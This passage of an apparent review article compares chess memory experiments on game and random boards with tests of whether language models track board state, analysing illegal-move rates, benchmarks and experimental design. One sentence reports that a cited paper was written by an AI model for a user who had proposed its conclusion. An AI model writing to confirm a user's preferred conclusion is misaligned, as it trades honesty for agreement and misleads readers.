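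Recall can also suffer when the position does not change. In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Waters and Gobet drew the pieces on the corners of the squares instead of in the middle, and players from weak amateurs to grandmasters recalled positions much less accurately. Waters and Gobet explain this by assuming that players must mentally move each piece back to the middle of its square before they can recognise a chunk, which takes an eighth of a second per piece in the CHREST model. So a large drop in recall does not necessarily mean that the material has lost any of its chess structure.

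### Constraints as a rival explanation

Vicente and Wang argued in 1998 that psychologists should study the structure of the material before they speculate about memory. Their *constraint attunement hypothesis* holds that experts remember more when the material obeys constraints that matter for the task and the experts attend to those constraints. Gobet and Waters quote them as writing, "The more constraint available, the greater the expertise advantage can be." The hypothesis relates the structure of the material to how much experts recall, but doesn't specify the mental processes involved.

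Vicente and Wang describe five levels of constraint in chess: the pieces and the board, the rules of movement, tactics, strategy, and the purpose of winning. A master who recognises an attack on one wing can expect certain pieces to stand behind it, and so has far fewer arrangements to consider when rebuilding the board than someone who doesn't recognise the attack.

Chunking theory and the constraint hypothesis both predict that experts lose most of their advantage on random boards, and both can explain why some of it remains. Under the constraint hypothesis, some remains because the usual random board still has the pieces of a real position. Each side has one king, about six pawns and seldom more than two knights, and experts might make better use of these regularities. Vicente and Wang therefore proposed choosing the pieces at random as well as their squares. They predicted that the experts'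 advantage would then disappear, while chunking theory predicts that a small one would remain.

Gobet and Waters ran this test with 36 players, from weak club players to seven grandmasters. Each player saw five boards of each of five kinds, for five seconds per board. To make a *truly random* board, a program repeatedly picked an empty square and put one of the twelve kinds of piece on it, each with equal probability. The five such boards they list each have at least two white kings. On other boards, they replaced only a third or two thirds of the pieces this way and left the rest in place.

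The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, associated with an extra 100 points on the British rating scale, which is about the difference between an average club player and a grandmaster. The players' figures are adjusted for age and general visual memory.

| Board | What remains of the game position | Players | CHREST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game | everything | 35 | 33.1 |
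| One third truly random | two thirds of the pieces, on their squares | 11 | 21.6 |
| Two thirds truly random | one third of the pieces, on their squares | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Usual random placement | all the pieces, on other squares | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Truly random | only the number of pieces | 5.2 | 6.1 |

A skill effect of 5.2 points, or about one and a quarter pieces, remained on the truly random boards. This contradicts Vicente and Wang's prediction and agrees with CHREST's. (The close match on game positions is no evidence for CHREST, because Gobet and Waters chose the networks to match the players there.)

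The effect is small and fairly uncertain, though. The simple correlation between rating and recall was .34, which is significant at the .025 level in a one-tailed test but only at about .04 in a two-tailed test. Grandmasters recalled 14.8% of the pieces on truly random boards, slightly less than the 16.3% recalled by the group below them.

Gobet and Waters looked for other explanations. Stronger players did not have better visual memory, were no better with the mouse and reported slightly less interest in random boards. They did not misplace more pieces either, and blind guessing would have helped very little, since placing 32 pieces on a truly random board yields about one correct placement. But Gobet and Waters concede that masters may identify individual pieces faster, which would help on any board, even without chunks. The experiment counts against the claim that skill makes no difference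 without constraints, but it doesn't prove that chance patterns cause the difference.

The constraint hypothesis better predicted the order of the effects. It predicted that the skill effect would shrink as more of the game position disappeared, and the estimates fall in that order, although the experiment was too small to distinguish the last three. CHREST's worst error was on boards with a third of the pieces replaced, where it predicted 53% recall for grandmasters, who managed 28%. Some players said they had concentrated on one part of any board that looked odd. Gobet and Waters got results closer to the players' when they restricted CHREST's simulated eye to two rows, but they had not recorded which players used this strategy.

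Random placement, random legal play and reflection each remove different regularities. For example, a left-to-right reflection keeps every attack and defence and only makes the position less familiar.

The skill effect also depends on how much of the position is randomised. When Gobet and Waters replaced about eight of 25 pieces, the effect fell from 35 points to 11. Replacing the other seventeen lowered it by only about six more points. Comparing only game positions with completely random ones would not have shown that most of the loss comes from replacing the first eight or so pieces.

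## How the experiment carries over to language models

Psychologists used random boards to find out why masters remember positions so well. They had no doubt that a master can look at a random board and name the legal moves. Researchers who give random positions to a language model want to know whether it has an accurate record of the position at all, which is a more basic question. The experiment needs several changes to test this.

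### Recall when the board stays in the prompt

In the recall task, the experimenter takes the board away after a few seconds, but a board in a prompt remains available while the model writes its answer. If the task is to repeat a FEN line, the model can copy it character by character, whether the pieces come from a real game or stand on random squares. This is closer to the task in which Chase and Simon's players copied a board in plain view. *Chunks in expert memory* tested players on both tasks, each with game and random boards, so its copying results are the better human comparison for a model with the board in its prompt.

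A standard language model retains nothing of text removed from its prompt, so deleting the board doesn't recreate the five-second look. The recall task would make more sense for recurrent networks, which Walker and Lyons compare with a transformer. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into a hidden state, which it updates with each new token. A tester could feed it a position and then have it rebuild the board from the hidden state alone.

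Nobody seems to have published the recall experiment itself with a text or vision model, using real and random boards and hiding the board while the model answers. Some studies come close. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives models ten human memory tasks, such as repeating a list of digits forwards or backwards. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) compares meaningful text with random text. It tests whether a model that has seen a string of random words one to three times rates it as more probable than an ordinary sentence it has not seen. Another version also shuffles the letters within each word.

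Other studies use boards but set different tasks. *RePAIR* (2026) hides positions in the middle of a chess game, and a network reconstructs them from the positions before and after them. In one example with a 25-move gap, the network placed the fixed pawns correctly and spread its probabilities for the other pieces over squares they could have reached. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) removes or replaces one piece in the starting position, so a model that answers from memory will describe the wrong board. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) has models convert pictures of randomly generated boards into grids of numbers, but the picture stays in view throughout.

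The closest equivalent to viewing time is probably the amount of text a model may write before it answers. According to *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, OpenAI's GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort used about five times as many tokens on random placements as on common opening positions. An experimenter who wants to know what a model tracks internally has to limit this text, because otherwise the model can write out the board after every move and read the latest version.

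Researchers also need a substitute for skill. They can compare small models with large ones, early with late stages of one model's training, or weak with strong chess-playing models. Training stages are the cleanest choice because the model's design and data stay the same and only the amount of training differs. Playing strength is the worst because a strong model may win through good strategy, and a weak one may still track the position of every piece correctly.

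With any of these substitutes, scores in the easy condition can reach their ceiling. Walker and Lyons's second-largest models already scored above 99.8% on real games, which left almost no room for improvement. Going up to the largest size therefore improved accuracy much more on random games than on real ones, the reverse of the skill effect in human players. This does not mean that the larger models depended less on familiar patterns.

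### What a drop on random material would prove

The argument from random positions to pattern use has three premises:

1. The rules are the same in every position.
2. Random play keeps the rules and removes the familiar patterns.
3. A model that tracks the state should therefore lose little on random material, and a model that relies on patterns should lose much.

The same chess rules are harder to apply in some positions than in others. After 1.e4 f6 2.Qh5+, the white queen attacks Black's king. Black has 18 moves that fit the way the pieces move, but 17 of them leave the king in check, so only 2...g6 is legal. A model that knew where every piece stands and how each one moves, but overlooked the check, could choose an illegal move 17 times out of 18. The same model would never choose an illegal move in the starting position, where all 20 of White's possible moves are legal. *Disentangling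 generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* treats legality as a fixed procedure that is no harder on random boards, but more than half of its random placements put the side to move in check.

Random play also probably does not remove the familiar patterns. They disappear only slowly in random legal games, as Campitelli and Gobet note, so most of the board still looks normal after a few random moves. Placing pieces at random removes more of the patterns, but it also changes the number of pieces and checks.

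Familiarity is hard to define. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* simulated 50 games of good engine moves and looked up each position in a database of more than 2.7 million master games to see when games reach new positions. Coverage, the share of positions that were in the database or had seven pieces or fewer, fell quickly after the opening and was lowest around move 30. So an ordinary middle game consists largely of positions that no master in the database ever reached. If such a position is familiar to a model, this must be because of smaller patterns within it, and nobody can count those in the training data of a commercial model.

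The third premise has the weakest support. Its defenders can cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (described in the same study), but it changed only how the pieces looked and did not require players to follow a game in their heads. Novices and experts had to detect double checks on boards that showed either the usual symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed them down, but errors stayed below 1% for both groups. Saariluoma's masters had to follow both real games and random legal moves in their heads, and they located far fewer pieces after 25 random moves than after 25 moves of a real game.

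A model could behave the same way if it learned the transition rule `δ` from examples. In real games, kings rarely walk to the middle of the board while the queens are still on it, so a model has few chances to learn how such moves change the state. It might update its record of the board correctly in ordinary games and make mistakes in random ones. Such a model would depend on familiar material, but it would still have a record of the board.

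A model that relies on patterns may also lose less accuracy on random games than the premise implies. If the tester accepts any legal move, the model can do well by advancing a pawn that has not moved yet, which is usually legal early in a game, random or not. A tester can prevent this by choosing the piece and asking only where it can move, as Toshniwal and colleagues do.

### Possible counterparts of chunks

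*Tokens* are the most literal counterpart of chunks. Many language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging strings that often occur together. The row `rnbqkbnr` appears in the FEN of every game's starting position, so a model may receive it as a few long tokens. After Black develops the king's knight, the row becomes `rnbqkb1r`, and a row of scattered pieces may be split into single characters. Unlike a chess player's chunk, a token does not record which squares the pieces occupy, so `pppppppp` is the same string on any row.

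This creates a problem for tests that supply the board. A model may fail on a random FEN line because it misreads the fragments, even if it can track a game perfectly from its moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* argues that dependence on familiar tokens is itself a reliance on patterns. That seems right for a study of generalisation, but in a study of state tracking it is a reading problem that needs a separate test. Walker and Lyons avoid this problem by giving each move a single token. Their training games and random test games contain the same 1,968 different moves, so no random game contains an unfamiliar token.

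*Memorised openings* resemble templates more than chunks. In template theory, as Campitelli and Gobet describe it, a master's memory of the starting position is linked to the move 1.e4 and the position after it, which is linked in turn to 1...c5 and the next position, and so on. A master can therefore follow a well-known opening and always have the right position in mind without working out any of the moves. A language model might do the same, and its answers on familiar openings would then match those of a model that tracks the board perfectly.

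A small change to an opening can reveal whether a model tracks the pieces or follows familiar sequences of moves. In the Ruy Lopez, after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6, White often retreats the bishop with 4.Ba4. If White plays 3.Be2 instead and Black still replies 3...a6, Ba4 is illegal because the bishop can't reach a4 from e2. A model will play it anyway if it follows the usual sequence instead of tracking the bishop's square. The two games have the same length, the same pieces and no checks, so comparing them avoids many of the difficulties of random play. But the comparison tests only one type of dependence on patterns, and a model could pass by remembering only the latest moves.

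*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) runs a similar test on whole boards, changing one piece so that a different move becomes best. A vision-language model kept its old move in 61.1% of cases, compared with 48.1% for a model that generates images. Keeping the old move suggests that a model responded to the rest of the position, though it may instead have noticed the change and misjudged its importance.

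*Local rules of thumb* are the hardest to detect. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a model can guess much of the board from the move number. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reconstructs the board from the activations after the first layer of a chess model, which contain very little information about the position. The reconstruction still reaches an F1 score of 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrongly added pieces. The score falls to 0.01 when it leaves out pieces on their starting squares. A test of state tracking should therefore score moved and unmoved pieces separately.

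### How small errors add up over a game

Suppose a model uses no patterns at all and makes an error in updating the state with probability `e` on each move. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, the chance that the state is still exact after `T` moves is

`(1 − e)^T`

Here `T` counts the moves of both sides. If `e` is 0.001, or one error per thousand moves, the state is still exact 92% of the time after 80 moves and 82% after 200. A researcher who compared 80-move real games with 200-move random games would therefore see a drop of ten percentage points from game length alone, even if familiarity had no effect.

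The difference in length can be much larger than this. The 10,000 real games in Walker and Lyons's test set average about 69 half-moves, while their random games, which are played to the end, average about 328. At the same error rate, the state would be exact after 93% of games with 69 half-moves and 72% of games with 328.

Illegal moves would increase too. If a wrong state leads to an illegal move one time in four, this tracker's illegal-move rate would be 1.9% after 80 moves and 4.5% after 200.

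At equal length, a researcher can turn the formula around and estimate the error per move from the exact-state accuracy `A`:

`e = 1 − A^(1/T)`

If a model has the exact state after 80 moves in 92% of real games and 82% of random ones, its error rate is about 0.10% per move in real games and 0.25% in random ones. Game length can't explain the difference, since both kinds of game have 80 moves.

The formula is only a first approximation. As Walker and Lyons note, a transformer can reread the earlier moves at every step, so a wrong answer after move 40 need not cause another after move 41. Even in a network that updates a hidden state, a misplaced piece may disappear from the record when another piece lands on its square. Researchers can check for such recoveries by comparing the number of games in which every state is exact with the number in which the final state is exact. If errors persist,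 the two counts should be equal, so a higher count for the final state means that the model sometimes recovers.

A model trained on human games may also do badly 300 half-moves into a game, even if the moves are sensible, because few games in its training data last that long. Walker and Lyons report accuracy in steps of 20 half-moves, so readers can see whether it declines steadily or drops sharply at a certain length.

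### A crossed design

This design is a proposal that nobody seems to have run in full. It takes positions from real games and from random legal play, and presents each one in two prompts. One prompt contains the current board in FEN and no history, and the other contains only the moves, so the correct answers are the same for both. The design can't use boards with randomly placed pieces because no list of moves leads to most of them.

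The table gives the illegal-move rate that different kinds of model should have in each condition.

| Model | Real game, board given | Random play, board given | Real game, moves only | Random play, moves only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracks the state exactly and knows the rules | low | low | low | low |
| Tracks the state with a small error per move | low | low | rises with length | rises equally with length |
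| Reads a board well but follows games by familiar patterns | low | low | low | high |
| Relies on familiar patterns for everything | low | high | low | high |
| Does not know the rules | high | high | high | high |

Positions from random games, shown as a board, serve as a control. If a model makes many illegal moves in this condition, it has trouble reading the board or applying the rules, so its failures when given only the moves are little evidence about tracking. The clearest sign of pattern-based tracking is a model that does well on real games in both forms and on random games when given the board, but badly on random games when given only the moves.

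A model that doesn't know the rules should be easy to recognise. In a position with 30 legal moves, guessing among the 1,968 moves in Walker and Lyons's data would produce a legal move about 1.5% of the time. But a model that has memorised many openings without learning the rules would fit the row for pattern users. Illegal moves can't distinguish such a model from a pattern user, and there may not be much difference between them.

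The tester should also ask the model, as a separate question, to write out the full position. A model that gets the position right but makes an illegal move has trouble with the rules, while one that gets the position wrong has probably failed to track it.

For the comparison between real and random games to be fair, they must match in at least four respects:

- Length, in half-moves. Walker and Lyons cut random games to the lengths of their real test games, always taking the shortest unused random game that was long enough.
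- Material. With fewer pieces on the board, there is less to track.
- The number of legal moves. A careless guess is more likely to be legal when there are 40 legal moves than when there are 10.
- Checks. The simplest solution is to leave out positions in check and test them separately.

Generating random games takes very little compute, so for each real position the tester can look for a random one with the same statistics. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* proposes future tests with rare but reachable positions matched for material and legal moves. It also argues that complete matching is impossible, because an unusual structure is what makes a position unfamiliar. This objection is fair, because matching can rule out specific explanations, such as the number of checks, but the arrangement of the pieces must still differ. Very strict matching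 might also select the random positions that look most like real ones.

Researchers who train their own models can run a stronger control. They can train one model on real games and another on random legal games, then test each model on both kinds. If random games are hard only for the model trained on real ones, the cause is unfamiliarity. If they are equally hard for both models, the random games are inherently harder.

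The amount of randomness should also vary, as in Gobet and Waters's experiment, which randomised a third, two thirds or all of the pieces. For example, every game could be 40 half-moves long, with the last 5, 10, 20 or all 40 random. The results would show whether performance falls gradually or drops after the first few random moves.

### How many positions the test needs

Suppose the true illegal-move rate is 2% on real games and 5% on random ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs this many positions in each condition:

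`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585`

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* used 500 positions of each kind, which would give about a 74% chance of detecting this difference. The differences in that study were much larger, so 500 was enough.

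The crossed design needs more positions, because it tests whether random play raises the illegal-move rate more when the model receives only moves. If the rate is 5% with random play and only moves, and 2% in the other three conditions, detecting the extra three percentage points takes about 930 independent positions per condition. The tester must also decide in advance whether to compare the increases in percentage points or as ratios. If random play raises the rate from 1% to 2% with a board and from 4% to 8% without one, the second increase is four times as large in percentage points, but the rate doubles in both cases.

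All these numbers depend on each position being independent evidence. Positions from the same game are not independent, since a single early error can cause errors in all of them. With five positions per game and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the number of positions needed rises from 585 to 1,053. Walker and Lyons account for this by resampling whole games to calculate confidence intervals. A tester with plenty of games can instead take one position from each.

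## Illegal moves in chess and their causes

An illegal move is the easiest chess error to detect, but a model could make one even if it represents the position of every piece correctly. To play legally, it must also represent the rules, apply them correctly and write the move in a form that the tester's software accepts. An illegal move therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the board, although people often treat it as proof.

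### Five kinds of illegal move

| Cause | Game so far | Illegal move | What is wrong | Failure of state tracking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misplaced piece | 1.e4 d5 2.exd5 Qxd5 3.Nc3 Qa5 4.d4 | `d8d6` | Black's queen left d8 two moves ago | Yes |
| Blocked path | 1.e4 e5 2.d3 Nc6 | `Bb5` | White's own pawn on d3 is in the bishop's way | Only if the model has lost the pawn |
| Ignored check | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bb5+ | `Nf6` | The bishop still attacks Black's king | Only if the model has lost a piece or the open diagonal |
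| Unknown rule | 1.e4 b6 2.Nf3 Ba6 3.g3 e6 4.Bg2 Nf6 | `O-O` (castling) | The king may not cross f1, which the bishop on a6 attacks | No, if the model knows where that bishop is |
| Faulty notation | 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 Nf6 | `Nd2` | Either white knight could go to d2 | No |

Blocked paths and ignored checks are hard to classify from the move alone. A model that plays `Bb5` in the second example may have lost track of the pawn on d3, or it may represent the pawn correctly but fail to account for it blocking the bishop. The tester can ask the model what stands on d3, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used that information when it chose its move. Illegal castling can also come from a loss of state, such as losing track of the fact that the king has already moved, or from a mistake about the rules, such as treating it as legal for the king to cross an attacked square.

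If the prompt contains the current board, a misplaced piece looks like a reading error, but it might be a tracking error. A model that works through several continuations before it answers has to follow those imagined moves, and it could confuse one of the resulting positions with the real one.

Models can also apply rules from outside the prompt. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models received the rules of a game in a formal language and had to work out the next state. In one case, the rules left out some constraints. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when the researchers asked about it directly, but during the tests it worked out the next states as if the constraints were there. It also made errors of form, such as repeatedly giving answers with invalid syntax for one game.

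### How the errors change with more training

In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues sorted their chess models' illegal moves by type. They had trained the models, which shared the design of OpenAI's 12-layer GPT-2 small, on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 good-quality games from a public collection. For the test, they used 1,000 positions from other games, each reached after 51 to 100 half-moves, and gave the models only the moves.

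Toshniwal and colleagues used two kinds of prompt, which tested whether the models could predict where a given piece could legally move or where a piece of a given kind stood. To make the second kind possible, they trained versions of the models on games in which they had added the piece's letter to a random 15% or 25% of the moves. They left out pawns, which have few possible moves.

In the table, the number before each slash is for the piece that moved next in the actual game, and the number after it is for another piece that could legally have moved. The error counts are per 1,000 positions and come from the models trained on plain notation.

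| Training games | Located the piece | Legal destination | Move unsuited to the piece | Blocked path | King left in check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000 | 91.3% / 89.3% | 74.0% / 65.5% | 168 / 173 | 48 / 90 | 40 / 80 |
| 50,000 | 98.2% / 98.6% | 92.9% / 85.8% | 16 / 15 | 30 / 54 | 25 / 72 |
| 200,000 | 100.0% / 99.6% | 97.7% / 91.9% | 1 / 4 | 10 / 26 | 12 / 49 |

Moves unsuited to the piece, the clearest tracking errors, nearly vanished with more training, while blocked paths and missed checks fell much more slowly. Adding piece letters during training had a similar effect. With 15,000 games, it cut unsuited moves from 168 to 20 for the piece that actually moved, but blocked paths rose from 48 to 58 and missed checks barely changed.

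Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to identify the piece it is about to move, but that tracking all the others remains hard. The model may instead track the other pieces correctly but have trouble computing what they attack. The missed checks give some support to this second explanation. With the largest training set, the king was in check in 33 positions where the tester asked for a move by a different, randomly chosen piece, and the model left the king in check in 16 of them. A piece that gives check has usually just moved, so its square is among the last few tokens of the prompt, and the model is unlikely to have lost track of it.

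Some of these questions also had no sensible answer, although the model was trained on sensible games. In one, Black's queen had only one legal move, to a square where it could be captured, and the model chose the square next to that one. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the higher error rate for pieces that did not move in the real game.

The models used the earlier moves. With the three training sets, the full model found a legal destination for the piece that actually moved in 74.0%, 92.9% and 97.7% of cases. A version that could see only the last 50 tokens, or about 25 half-moves, did so in 69.5%, 86.0% and 95.8% of cases.

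### Full games from 2023 to 2026

General chatbots became known for illegal moves in 2023. That year, one player posted six games in which ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-3.5, was given only the moves. In four games, the player used a special prompt and repeated all the moves so far at every turn. ChatGPT won two of these by checkmate without making an illegal move. In the third, it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20, and in the fourth, it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. In the other two games, the player used a conversational prompt, and ChatGPT could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one and move 14 in the other.

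Another OpenAI model of that year, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did much better. It was built to continue a text instead of holding a conversation. Players found that it consistently made legal moves and played at around 1,800 Elo, though they did not measure an error rate. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's training data included recorded games only between players rated 1,800 or higher. This may help explain OpenAI's lead in chess, but the quotation does not cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the connection is a guess.

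Later tests used more games but gave the models more help. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. On each turn a model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move, but it didn't see the history. It lost the game if it gave three invalid replies in a row or took ten steps without moving. Ordinary models lost this way in 71.9% of games, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

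These figures combine illegal moves with other invalid replies. They are also weak evidence about state tracking, since a model could ask for the legal moves and copy one. On the project's page, Saplin treats moves that models invented despite having the list as a sign of hallucination and poor instruction-following. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* reports that most models in 2024 lost through such errors or dragged the game out to the move limit, and that the more capable reasoning models of 2025 largely overcame both problems.

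Kolasani and colleagues also removed the list of legal moves for two reasoning models, both at low effort. With a draw counted as half a win, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. Each setting had 30 games, so o4-mini's improvement may well be chance, but the model clearly didn't depend on the list.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better picture of how well models keep to legal moves without help. The models played each other on Kaggle and received the current position in FEN notation and the moves played so far, but no list of legal moves. After an invalid move, the software told the model only that the move was invalid, and the model lost the game if three retries also failed. The software accepted small slips in notation, such as a missing check symbol, but the retry count still includes badly formatted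 replies as well as illegal moves.

The weaker models needed only about 10% to 20% of their retries in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this partly to memorised openings and suggest that later positions were more complex. Checks may also contribute, since one common error was a move that left the king in check. The number of retries a model needed also depended closely on its opponent's strength. Strong opponents presumably give more checks, so part of a model's illegal-move rate may depend on whom it plays.

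Two sources cover newer models. *ChessBench* (2026) is a short paper that Anthropic's model Claude wrote for a user who had proposed its conclusion. It quotes "coherence" scores from a benchmark of the same name. Each score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. The paper doesn't specify what the prompts contained. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against chess engines and gave it the current and earlier positions in FEN. They report playing strength but no illegal-move rate.

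| Model | Supplied | Reasoning setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Games posted in 2023** | | | |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | moves only | none | illegal moves in 4 of 6 games |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | moves only | none | consistently legal, no rate |
| **Kolasani and colleagues** | | | |
| GPT-4o | board and legal moves on request | none | 0% of games lost through invalid replies |
| DeepSeek-R1 | same | reasoning model | 60% |
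| o3 | same | low and medium | 0% at both |
| **Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | FEN and moves | default | fewer than 0.2 retries per game |
| GPT-5.2 | same | default | typically well below 1 |
| o3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast | same | default | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | same | default | more than 5, often more than 10 |
| ***ChessBench*** | | | |
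| GPT-5.4 | not specified | not specified | coherence 0.915 |
| GPT-5.5 | same | same | coherence 0.890 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | same | same | coherence 0.810 |
| Claude Fable 5 | same | same | coherence 0.764 |
| **Bhaskar and colleagues** | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | current and earlier FENs | high | rated 2,071, no rate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | same | high | rated 2,201, no rate |

The tests count different things, so their results can't be compared directly. o3 never lost a game through invalid replies in *LLM Chess*, where it could ask for the legal moves, but it needed a retry about once a game in *Game Arena*, where it couldn't.

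### Why a rate per move misleads

Suppose 99.5% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets through a game in which it makes 40 moves without an illegal one is

`0.995^40 ≈ 0.82`

A model with an apparently excellent rate of legal moves would still make an illegal move in almost one game in five. If 99% of its moves are legal, it has a 67% chance of finishing a game without an illegal move, and at 99.9% the chance is 96%. To finish 99 games out of 100 without one, it could make only about one illegal move in 4,000.

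By the same arithmetic, if Claude Fable 5 made 40 moves a game and its errors were independent, its coherence score of 0.764 would correspond to about 99.3% of its moves being legal and 77% of its games being free of illegal moves. The score does not mean that about a quarter of its moves were illegal. The two Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, so at least four out of five of their games had no invalid moves.

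Errors are not really independent, however. Suppose a model makes no illegal moves for 30 moves and then has a 2% chance of making one on each of the last ten. Its average is still 99.5% and its chance of a clean game is still 82%, but a test that stopped at move 30 would find no errors. Errors can also collect in a few games. A model that makes 20 illegal moves in 100 games of 40 moves also averages 99.5%, but if all 20 come from five difficult games, 95 games are clean instead of about 82.

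Forfeits are also a poor measure when the rules allow retries, because a model that makes an illegal move in every game but always corrects it never forfeits.

### What illegal moves and legal games prove

*ChessBench* makes the most direct argument that illegal moves show the lack of an adequate internal board. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without a list of legal moves and 73% of the time with one. But the list would help just as much if the model had a perfect record of the board and couldn't work out the legal moves from it. *ChessBench* acknowledges that this result alone doesn't confirm that the model lacks a board record, but still concludes that the problem is state tracking. Even with the list, 27% of the moves were illegal, and these can be explained without assuming that the model lost track of a piece or didn't know a rule.

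Bhaskar and colleagues provide evidence that a model can identify where the pieces are more reliably than it can work out legal moves. They connected a small language model to a chess network that reads the board, and trained the combination to answer questions. It correctly answered 99.97% of questions about which pieces stand where, both in the current position and after up to eight further moves. On questions about legal moves, captures and attacks, it scored 98.97% for the current position and 96.07% after further moves. When they then trained it to recommend moves with explanations, the first version still suggested illegal ones. The size of the gap may not apply to chatbots, because they have no such network attached and questions about legal moves, captures and attacks often need longer answers.

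*ChessBench* compares models with people and gives anyone who has learned the rules a coherence of about 1, but cites no data. People do make illegal moves, and the Laws of Chess set penalties for them. Players also usually have the board in front of them. When Campitelli and Gobet's Class A players followed two games at once without a full board, they misplaced about a quarter of the pieces.

A chess columnist in The Spectator draws a more cautious conclusion from games between language models, calling their "mental model" of the world deficient. That claim is easier to defend, because a model's record of the board can be wrong about one square and right about the other 63. Some illegal moves are better evidence of a wrong record than others. ChatGPT's attempt to capture its own queen, for example, is better explained by losing track of the queen than by misunderstanding a rule. If a tester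 found many such moves, and the model also described the squares involved wrongly, there would be a good case that it had lost track of the position.

A legal game is even weaker evidence for a world model. In *LLM Chess*, GPT-4o never lost through invalid replies, but it could copy its moves from a list of legal moves. It drew 90% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, which doesn't suggest much understanding of the position. Even a model that receives only the moves can rely on familiar openings for a while. In *Game Arena*, all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second set of games from 20 different openings. The pattern of retries was similar, so the strong models' low retry rates did not depend on the Sicilian.

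A single game without illegal moves could also be luck. A model whose moves are legal 95% of the time will still complete 40 moves without an illegal one in about 13% of games.

In one of the six ChatGPT games, the player who posted them deliberately chose a bizarre opening, and ChatGPT still gave checkmate on move 19, with at least six black pieces contributing to the mate. The player considered this game conclusive. It is good evidence against pure recall of whole games, because nobody is likely to have played it before. It is weaker evidence that the model keeps a complete and reliable representation of the board, since the same model broke down on move 20 of another game with the same prompt.

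### Ability that the prompt may hide

Some argue that judging language models by their illegal moves underestimates them, because the results depend heavily on the prompt. A ChatGPT model that failed by move 8 in conversation could play a whole game legally with a different prompt. In *LLM Chess*, o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3% in the standard test, which showed the board as a drawing made of chess symbols, and 95.0% when it received the board as FEN instead. It scored 96.7% when the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, so it only had to choose one.

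Whether better play under a new prompt reveals a hidden ability depends on what the prompt adds. A list of legal moves spares the model from working out which moves are legal, so success with the list can't show that the model could have done this itself. Replacing a drawing of the board with a FEN line adds no information about where the pieces stand, so the improvement suggests that the model had trouble reading the drawing. Repeating the moves of the game also leaves the model to track the position. ChatGPT's best games are therefore evidence of an ability that the conversational prompt didn't bring out.

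Even with the best prompt, that model still made illegal moves on moves 20 and 33. When the same player had it keep a FEN line up to date during another game, it made its first illegal move on move 7. A tester who tries many prompts and reports the best game will overestimate the model, so testers should choose the prompt on one set of games and measure the error rate on another.

A language model may also play badly because it predicts what a weak player would do. In a game a user posted in 2023, White began 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct copied White's king moves until the kings stood on h3 and h6. White then brought out a knight, and the model copied that too. White's next pawn move exposed the model's king to check from a bishop. The model moved its king back to g6, and White's knight took the pawn on e5 with checkmate.

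A model that usually played at around 1,800 Elo lost in nine moves, presumably because the text no longer looked like a game between good players, but all its moves were legal. Weak players' recorded games contain bad moves but very few illegal ones, so imitation of weak play explains low playing strength much better than illegal moves. Imitation might explain some illegal moves in a chat where earlier ones remain in the transcript, because the most likely continuation may be another illegal move.

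Models can also make fewer illegal moves when they have more room to reason, but it is hard to tell whether the extra text reveals a record of the board the model already had or lets the model build one as it writes. At the lowest reasoning settings, which leave the least room to build such a record, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* found that GPT-5 made illegal moves in 33.8% of test positions, even though each prompt contained the board. Many of the positions were deliberately unfamiliar.

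## Unfamiliar positions when the board is given

Tests that supply the current board measure how well a model uses the rules in unfamiliar positions, not whether it can track a game.

### Openings, random games and random boards

GPT-5's illegal-move rate of 33.8% comes from a test of this kind. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave models 500 positions in each of three classes:

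- *Well-known openings.* They worked outwards from the starting position and took the first 500 positions that occur in at least 1,000 games in an online database of master games.
- *Random legal play.* Each side made ten random legal moves. They discarded positions that appear in the database.
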